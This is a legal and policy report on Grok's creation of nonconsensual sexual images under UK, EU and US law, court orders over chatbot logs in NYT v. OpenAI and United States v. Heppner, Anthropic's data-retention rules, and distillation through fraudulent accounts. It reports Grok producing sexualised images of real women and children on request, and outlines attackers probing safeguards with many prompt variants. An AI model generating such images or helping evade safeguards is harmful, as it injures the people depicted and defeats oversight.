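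Under these duties, the paywall was at best a weak mitigation. It reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not stop other users from seeing them. The technical block was a real mitigation and could count toward compliance from the day it worked. Neither could make up for the lack of the updated risk assessment that X should have completed before it released the feature. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* similarly concludes that the January measures reduce X's future exposure but do not end the inquiry into what it did earlier.

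A country block is harder to assess. Ofcom says the act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. X could therefore comply by hiding an illegal image from UK users only. But the block of 14 January depended on where the person making the image was, not who could see it. Someone in a country with no relevant law could still generate a picture of a British woman in her underwear and post it on X, where her neighbours could see it.

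A company that blocks its whole service in the UK gets more protection. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can start this process only while a breach is continuing. A site that shuts out UK users is no longer in breach, even if it could easily reopen. Griffiths suggested letting courts make orders in advance and letting Ofcom demand interim action in urgent cases. With the power to demand interim action, Ofcom might have been able to order X to switch off the edit feature in the first week of January.

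### The app that Ofcom could not investigate

On 3 February Ofcom explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. A chatbot falls outside the act if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. An image that Grok makes for one person in its own app generally falls outside the act unless it is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to check the user's age.

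Suppose a man in Leeds uploads a colleague's holiday photo to Grok's website in March 2026, asks for a nude version and keeps it on his phone. He has committed a crime, because creating or requesting such an image without consent has been illegal in the UK since 6 February. But Ofcom can at most ask xAI whether it checked that he was an adult. If he posts the picture on X, X's duties apply.

Data protection law may fill part of this gap, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone publishes the altered version. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened its own investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and whether Grok had suitable safeguards against making harmful images from that data.

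The government also promised to change the law. On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, set out plans to close the chatbot loophole, according to City AM. The government had already announced a ban on nudification tools, which make people in photographs appear naked. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton notes doubts about whether the ban would cover a system like Grok, which has many other uses.

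Ofcom has since narrowed its investigation of X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom found a gap in the age checks on pornography on X, unrelated to the reports about Grok, and that X fixed it at once. Although a repair does not legally erase an earlier breach, the fix led Ofcom in October to set aside the duties specific to children, without making a finding on them, and concentrate on illegal content.

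As of 14 October, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision in the main case, and it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission acted first to preserve evidence, ordering X on 8 January to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content. It meant the documents should still exist when the Commission asked for them, though it did not oblige X to hand anything over.

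On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. Article 34 of the Act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing a service's features. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X also had to send the Commission a risk assessment before deploying any Grok features with a critical impact on its risks.

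EU law therefore recognises restricting a feature as a form of mitigation, but the restriction has to be effective. The paywall is unlikely to meet that standard, since subscribers could still make the same images. The technical block might meet it on X. No later restriction can satisfy the duty to send an assessment before launch.

The country block had a particular weakness in the EU because it applied only where the images were illegal. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, so in January 2026 X could have decided that some states had no such law yet. But the Digital Services Act also covers harm to women and to people's wellbeing, so X had to deal with that risk even where the images were still legal.

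Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Replying that the reports predate the December feature would not help X much, because the separate assessment before launch exists for new features. X might also reply that Grok belongs to a different company, but Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X's assessment must cover. That argument is stronger for the Grok account on X than for an app that people can use without visiting X.

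By 3 December 2026, after ten months, the Commission had not decided the case. That is a long time for someone whose picture is online, but it is not slow compared with the Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements. The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

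A new EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will solve the problem when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones.

### American law and the company's defence

American federal law deals mainly with publishing and removing the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that has blocked the feature but ignores a removal request still breaks that rule. The duty took effect too late to help the victims in January. According to The Record, almost 30% of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still on X at least a week after someone had flagged them. Such images can also be illegal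 under the much stricter federal laws on child sexual abuse material, whatever restrictions the company adopts.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer protection laws. The states argue that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, advertised a "spicy mode", and falsely told the public that they had strong protections. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting both X and Grok as safe.

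Under this theory, announcing a restriction can increase a company's liability. If the company tells consumers that it has blocked sexual deepfakes and the block does not work, the announcement may itself be deceptive. The theory also helps the states answer a defence under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The law gives a company much less protection for its own advertising, and arguably for pictures its own model made.

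*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total depends on whether the court counts, for example, three million images or a few false statements. California announced an investigation in January, but Barmann found no public update on it. Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March, and *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes suits by people who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs. According to Clubic, SpaceX had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for investors before the states sued.

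The company blames users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. The company says it also closes accounts and notifies the police. In July it sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Musk had earlier said critics wanted an "excuse for censorship".

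People who ask for these images may be committing crimes, as the company rightly says, but the British and European duties concern how X designs and runs its service, so a user's guilt does not excuse X. The claim that users had to work hard to get the images is also hard to reconcile with what happened in January, when a few words in a public reply were often enough. The censorship argument is stronger against a ban on all sexual content than against a rule about sexual images of real people who have not consented.

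### What regulators could see

Ofcom contacted X within weeks of the feature's release, without needing a report from the company first. Grok's account published its pictures, often directly below the requests, so researchers could collect both. Regulators could also run their own tests. An updated version of Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023) records that Ofcom staff examined X and Grok on X in February and March 2026, using Ofcom-managed accounts. The public posts provided evidence of what people had made with Grok, which an inspection of the model under the AI Act would not.

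Outside researchers still depended on X for data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

Outsiders could see almost nothing of private use. They could not count the images that people made in Grok's app or on its website, find out how often Grok refused, or see what users saved and sent to a victim's classmates by private message. The January restrictions also made public posts a worse guide to total use. Once Grok's account stopped posting such pictures, any count based on public posts would fall, even if many of the same users had moved to the app. There is good evidence that the flood of images on X subsided, but none that the total number made fell by as much.

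The company has the missing figures, and regulators can demand some of them. Ofcom has used its formal powers to get information from X and has pressed xAI for answers about the standalone service. The police may learn of individual cases from xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But Harrison Dupré describes these reports as useless and writes that the center has said more than 90% of them lack key information. The Commission's order to preserve Grok's records expires at the end of December 2026 unless the Commission extends it again.

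## Chat records in court: The New York Times v. OpenAI and United States v. Heppner

People usually type far more private things into ChatGPT or Claude than they post on X. Two cases in the federal court in Manhattan tested how well the law protects these conversations. In The New York Times v. OpenAI, publishers suing for copyright infringement obtained 20 million conversations between ChatGPT and people who had no part in the dispute. In United States v. Heppner, prosecutors won the right to read what the defendant had written to Claude about his defence.

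### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers and many authors brought similar suits, and 16 cases ended up together before Judge Sidney Stein, with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handling disputes over evidence. The publishers wanted chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT gave their articles to users. But OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, so some of the evidence was disappearing during the litigation.

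In January 2025 Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI never said it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if the user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

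In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote that the order affected people with ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro or Team accounts and businesses using the API on ordinary terms. Wang clarified two weeks later that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, was also exempt. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

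Stein refused to narrow the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People also delete chats because they are embarrassing, and nobody seems to have shown which reason is more common. The better argument for the order is that a judge can release preserved data later but cannot recover deleted data.

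The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement, and the Southern District of New York approved their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October. The order allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September but required it to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may therefore still hold a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025, although it no longer has to keep one from someone in Leeds. Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could open the archive and that OpenAI would not give it to the Times "at this time".

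Other companies that keep AI logs could face a similar order. The law firm Duane Morris advises them to build systems that can pause deletion for one group of users, one region or one product (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). A company that can do this can offer a judge a narrower alternative to keeping all its logs.

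### Twenty million conversations

The publishers received conversations from an earlier period, December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample left out Enterprise, Edu, API and ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) customers.

The parties used a sample because OpenAI said it compresses old chats. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said its staff can see a compressed chat's date and a few other details, but must decompress each conversation to search its text. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

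The sides then disagreed about what OpenAI had offered. OpenAI said it had meant to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample. OpenAI reports that the publishers had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were related to their work, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these with search terms and by matching strings of words from the articles. For the rest, the parties would rely on labels produced by software, without anyone reading the conversations.

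In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and she confirmed the order on 3 December. She found that the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's defences, which seems right. OpenAI says its use of the articles is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. It had also told the public that reproducing articles was a "rare bug", and to test that claim the publishers needed to know what people did in all the other conversations. Labels might have given them that information, but they would have had to trust OpenAI's own software and searches.

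OpenAI's privacy objection was stronger. Before handing over the sample, the company ran the conversations through software to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. It told Stein that this process was not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to tell his wife, the mayor, that he has lost their savings trading options. Even without his name and email address, the message still describes his marriage and finances, and a reader from the same town may recognise him. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times produce its staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

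On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, given the protections in place. He did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance, because a district judge overturns this kind of ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also upheld her refusal to let OpenAI run its own search instead. OpenAI says it delivered the data under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

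In the order, the court also made the broader privacy point that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of its business. Rakoff (2026) quoted this point six weeks later in *United States v. Heppner*. Nobody can use a hosted model without sending text to its provider, so if sending text weakens a person's claim to privacy, the claim is weak for almost everyone with a consumer account.

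Those users also had no chance to object, so they depended on OpenAI to object for them, which another provider might not have done. In a separate copyright case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers, and Wang cited that case against OpenAI.

### What OpenAI said it could search

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected articles and books, so they could show that copying at its worst. Wang also found that the witness OpenAI had chosen to testify about its data was not properly prepared, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's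 *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

The witness testified again in April, and in July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about what it could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In May 2025, OpenAI had said it could not search a large set of chat logs for specific content without designing a custom system. The publishers say the April testimony showed that OpenAI had already run such searches, some before the publishers sued. The public version of the motion blacks out much of that testimony, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong it is.

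They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, continuing to delete some after the May 2025 order, and replacing millions of the logs they had picked for the sample. They say OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million conversations that they are "unusable". In December, OpenAI had warned Stein that the same process would leave too much private information in the conversations.

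These are the publishers' allegations, and OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample. The publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence, to find that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and to tell the jury so. Under the federal rules on lost electronic evidence, a judge can order measures to repair the harm a deletion causes the other side, but may tell a jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. A provider that deletes chats on a fixed schedule has a good defence against a claim of such intent until it should expect a lawsuit. If it continues the schedule after that, it can face sanctions.

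The dispute also matters to police forces and regulators, which will usually have to accept a provider's account of what it can find when they ask for old conversations. The publishers say it took them two years to get an accurate answer, even with a court order, expert witnesses and sworn testimony.

### Heppner's 31 documents

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in a public company, GWG Holdings, of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He later gave the contents to his lawyers and argued that the documents were privileged.

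Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and their lawyer, are kept confidential, and are made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements, and he explained why in a written opinion a week later.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also addressed the argument that using Claude is more like typing in an online word processor than talking to someone, replying that using a word processor does not make a document privileged and that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people.

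Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy at the second step, confidentiality. In the version he cited, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. For the same reason, he held that Heppner had given up any privilege in information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude.

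Rakoff thought the third requirement, seeking legal advice, was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have worked like an accountant or other expert who helps a lawyer and whose conversations with the client can be privileged. But Heppner acted on his own, and when prosecutors asked Claude for legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer. The documents did not become privileged when he later shared them with his lawyers.

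Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, even though they later affected it, so that claim failed too.

The privacy policy therefore mattered less than some commentary implied. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) stresses that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude and gives the lack of confidentiality as the reason privilege did not apply. But even with better privacy terms, Claude would not have been his lawyer. Zero data retention would not have kept the documents from the FBI either, because agents found them at his home rather than getting them from Anthropic.

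The reasoning about privacy terms also seems too broad. Email companies reserve the right to disclose messages to the authorities, yet a client who emails a lawyer does not normally lose privilege. If such a policy were enough on its own to defeat privilege, much ordinary legal correspondence would be at risk. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI for a legal matter automatically waives privilege, and describes the opinion as applying traditional principles.

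### A tool or a third party?

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists as the paired ruling. The plaintiff was representing herself in an employment dispute and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI, and the judge refused.

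The federal rule on work product in civil cases covers documents that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. A party generally loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so typing into it is not such a disclosure.

The facts explain some of the difference. Warner had no lawyer, so she wanted to protect thinking that a lawyer would otherwise have done. Heppner had lawyers but was working without them. AI Law Wiki suggests that the criminal setting also made Rakoff more sceptical. But the judges also seem to disagree about what a chatbot is. Rakoff compared typing into Claude to sharing information with any third party, and he expressly declined to follow an earlier Manhattan decision, *Shih v. Petal Card*, that had protected a party's own work.

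Under the Michigan approach, a provider's privacy terms matter much less, because a user's opponent doesn't become likely to read a chat just because OpenAI keeps it for years. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a litigant's protection may depend on where the case is heard.

Prompts that lawyers write themselves are more likely to be protected. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California held that prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT were work product. That fits with Rakoff's opinion, since the prompts could reveal the lawyers' thinking about their case. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) describes Rakoff's remarks about what he might protect on other facts as more interesting than the result.

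### Thirty days of Fable 5

A provider can most reliably keep a client's chats out of court by not storing them. Some critics thought OpenAI's privacy arguments drew attention to how much user data it kept. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont says that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

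But deleting chats makes it harder for a provider to find misuse. Anthropic made this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Until then, business customers could arrange for zero data retention. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats the company already kept.

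According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt to see if one works. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled process, for example when software flags something. The system records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter the record.

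Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. A 30-day period is long enough to notice an attack that unfolds over a week, but it is much less useful to someone who sues a year later, unless a classifier flagged the relevant conversation.

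Customers who needed zero retention objected at once. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted that the terms would be "a giant no on client work". Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, warned customers that Fable 5 involved practices that differed from the commitments in their contracts, and offered the model only to firms that chose to switch it on. Fable 5 had just set a record on Harvey's benchmark of complex legal tasks, though it scored only 13.3%.

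A firm could still use Fable 5 for its marketing and an older Claude model for client files, because customers can allow data retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others (Anthropic, *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*). Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, reminded lawyers that the retention rule stayed in place when Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the export order.

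In September Anthropic began letting eligible customers temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. Retention for 30 days is still the default, although *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents the change as a reversal. Anthropic can withdraw the permission, and its live classifiers still check every request. The longer-term replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme in which flags go to the customer instead of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says it designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, some of whom work under rules about who may see privileged legal material.

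Under that scheme, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. A court can still demand the records, but it would normally demand them from the customer. That is better for a law firm's clients, because the firm can recognise privileged documents, which Anthropic could not easily do, and object before anyone else reads them. However, the firm must stop deleting relevant logs once it expects a lawsuit.

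### What each kind of account leaves behind

OpenAI's terms and the copyright orders give a fairly concrete comparison. The first column covers ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro.

| | Consumer ChatGPT | ChatGPT Enterprise | API with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long OpenAI keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | It does not store them |
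| Training on chats | Depends on the user's settings | Not by default | Not by default |
| May 2025 preservation order | OpenAI had to keep deleted chats | Exempt | Nothing to preserve |
| Sample of 20 million | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| What a court could later get from OpenAI | Every chat it still has | Whatever the administrators' settings have left | Account records, but normally no chats |

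The exemption for Enterprise came from how the parties and the judge handled one copyright case, and it doesn't give business customers general immunity. If an employee sued her company and claimed its managers had used ChatGPT Enterprise to decide whom to dismiss, a court could order the company to produce those chats.

Zero data retention is stronger protection because the provider has nothing to hand over, but a court might still order it to start keeping records. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing website to preserve data that its servers held only briefly in memory. Copies also often exist elsewhere. The software company that built the application may keep its own log, and the user may save the answers, as Heppner did.

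In most lawsuits the provider is not a party, and a lawyer who wants an opponent's chats will first ask the opponent for them. Asking the provider instead has been risky, because the Stored Communications Act may forbid it to give messages to a private litigant. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley expressed doubt that the act covers ChatGPT, which may encourage more lawyers to try. If a consumer has deleted a chat from their account, lawyers could then seek OpenAI's copy.

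### What lawyers owe their clients

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege. It covers nearly everything they learn in representing a client, whether or not a court could order them to disclose it. A lawyer can therefore break a professional rule by putting a client's information into the wrong tool, even if nobody asks for the chat in court.

The main American guidance for lawyers using AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since each state regulates its own lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do, check its output as carefully as the task requires, and supervise colleagues who use it. They should read the provider's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. If they bill by the hour, they may not charge for time the tool saved them.

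The strictest part concerns tools that learn from what users type, because such a tool might later reveal one client's information to someone else. Before entering information about the representation into one of these tools, lawyers have to explain the particular risks and get the client's informed consent. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Later state opinions, such as Texas's Opinion 705 of February 2025, also apply the existing duties of competence and confidentiality to the new tools.

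This guidance does not clearly cover Fable 5's retention rule. Anthropic says it does not train on business customers' data without explicit permission, so the rule on learning tools may not apply. But the company keeps the text for 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. A lawyer therefore has to rely on the general duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, which depends on how sensitive the information is and what safeguards are available. A business account with 30-day retention is probably fine for a routine lease, but a careful lawyer working on a secret merger would use a zero-retention service or ask the client first.

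The risk is greatest for lawyers whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A lawyer defending a client accused of hacking may paste in the malicious code and ask how it works. A classifier could easily flag that prompt, and a reviewer at Anthropic might then read part of the defence file.

After *Heppner*, lawyers should talk to clients about chatbots at the start of a case, because people under investigation will ask a chatbot about it whether or not their lawyer approves. The lawyer should tell them that prosecutors or opponents may be able to read those chats, and that they should not paste in the lawyer's advice. If an AI model would help the client with a task, such as building a timeline from thousands of emails, the lawyer can give written instructions to use one and provide an account on the firm's own terms. Rakoff said only that such an arrangement "might arguably" bring the chats within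 the privilege, so even then the client should leave out anything that would be disastrous if a prosecutor read it.

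## Moonshot: accounts under false identities and published weights

A provider can record everything an account does without knowing who is using it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), the accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of these, about a fifth, to Moonshot, over 13 million to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

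Anthropic says it identified Moonshot because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence but does not include it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. When TechInformed covered the accusation, none of the three companies had replied.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large set of prompts and saves its answers. Training then adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to give the saved answer to each prompt. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

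Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling another company's model against that company's terms. Breach of contract is the clearest legal claim, but hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up under another name. Copyright is a poor fit because American law does not protect text without a human author. American developers are also awkward plaintiffs. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* points out that they built their own models largely from other people's content, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

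Any rule that depends on knowing the customer is hard to enforce against distillation. A request to analyse sales data is harmless from almost anyone, and it breaks Anthropic's rules only when the sender is barred or plans to use the answer in a way the rules forbid. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across many accounts, since a single prompt could look innocent. A legal rule that bars certain customers has a similar weakness, because the provider knows only the names they give.

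### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. CyberScoop reports that he did not explain how the government knew. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* that a Moonshot employee joked that building a frontier model in 15 days, counting from Fable's release on 1 July, deserved a Guinness record.

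The joke leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale, and a developer could use distillation for just the last stage of training. Even so, the dates make it hard to believe that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. China's Commerce Ministry also complained about the lack of evidence, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

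In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop, the advisory names Moonshot among six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations. The official accusation has become more detailed, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has shown that Moonshot built K3 or its successor, K3.1 Pro, by distillation.

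### What an identity check establishes

For an ordinary account, a provider typically asks for an email address and often a phone number and a payment card. These show that somebody controls the number and can pay, but not who that person works for. Since 2025 OpenAI has also asked some API customers for a government-issued identity document before they can use certain advanced models. The document is much better evidence of who opened the account, but it doesn't show who will use it.

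A provider can check a business by looking it up in a company register and emailing an address on the company's own domain. The provider then knows that the company exists but may still not know who owns it.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional limits to cover ownership. Until then, a Chinese company could sometimes use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic now bars companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those regions.

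"Indirectly" can be difficult to apply. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Singapore firm, which is below the limit. But the Shanghai company controls the Dutch company, which controls the Singapore firm. The US Treasury follows this chain of control when it applies sanctions, although its threshold is 50% or more. Anthropic's rule is also about control, so the Singapore firm should probably assume that it cannot use Claude.

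Lawyers who handle acquisitions should therefore read the target's AI contracts. A German manufacturer that sells 55% of its shares to a buyer in Shanghai may lose access to Claude on the day the sale closes, even if its staff, offices and use of the model stay the same.

Providers check applicants most thoroughly for security work, where they may unlock abilities that their classifiers normally block. Anthropic, for example, asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program who they are and what work they do. Such checks suit a small group with an unusual need, but a provider could not easily repeat them for hundreds of millions of users.

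It can also judge accounts by their conduct. For one report on hacking, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations and banned between March 2025 and March 2026. A provider can judge an account this way without knowing the user's name, but only after the account has done something suspicious.

After the February discovery, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudulent customers used most. According to CyberScoop, it has since accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. Anthropic can evidently detect such campaigns, but it detected these only after they had collected millions of answers.

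According to The Next Web, the September advisory recommends that companies quietly degrade service for users they suspect. An innocent customer could then get worse answers without knowing, which is more dangerous than a closed account for a lawyer relying on the model's reading of a contract. A customer who paid for one level of service and secretly received a lower one might also have a claim for breach of contract or deceptive practices.

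### Customers the provider never meets

Many people use a model without dealing with its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, where the cloud company signs the contract, sends the bill and holds the customer's details. Amazon has told customers of its cloud AI service, Bedrock, that the companies behind the models cannot see their prompts or answers. A law firm may choose Bedrock for that reason, but the developer then depends on Amazon to notice a campaign spread across many accounts. Anthropic says it now shares technical signs of distillation with cloud companies and other laboratories.

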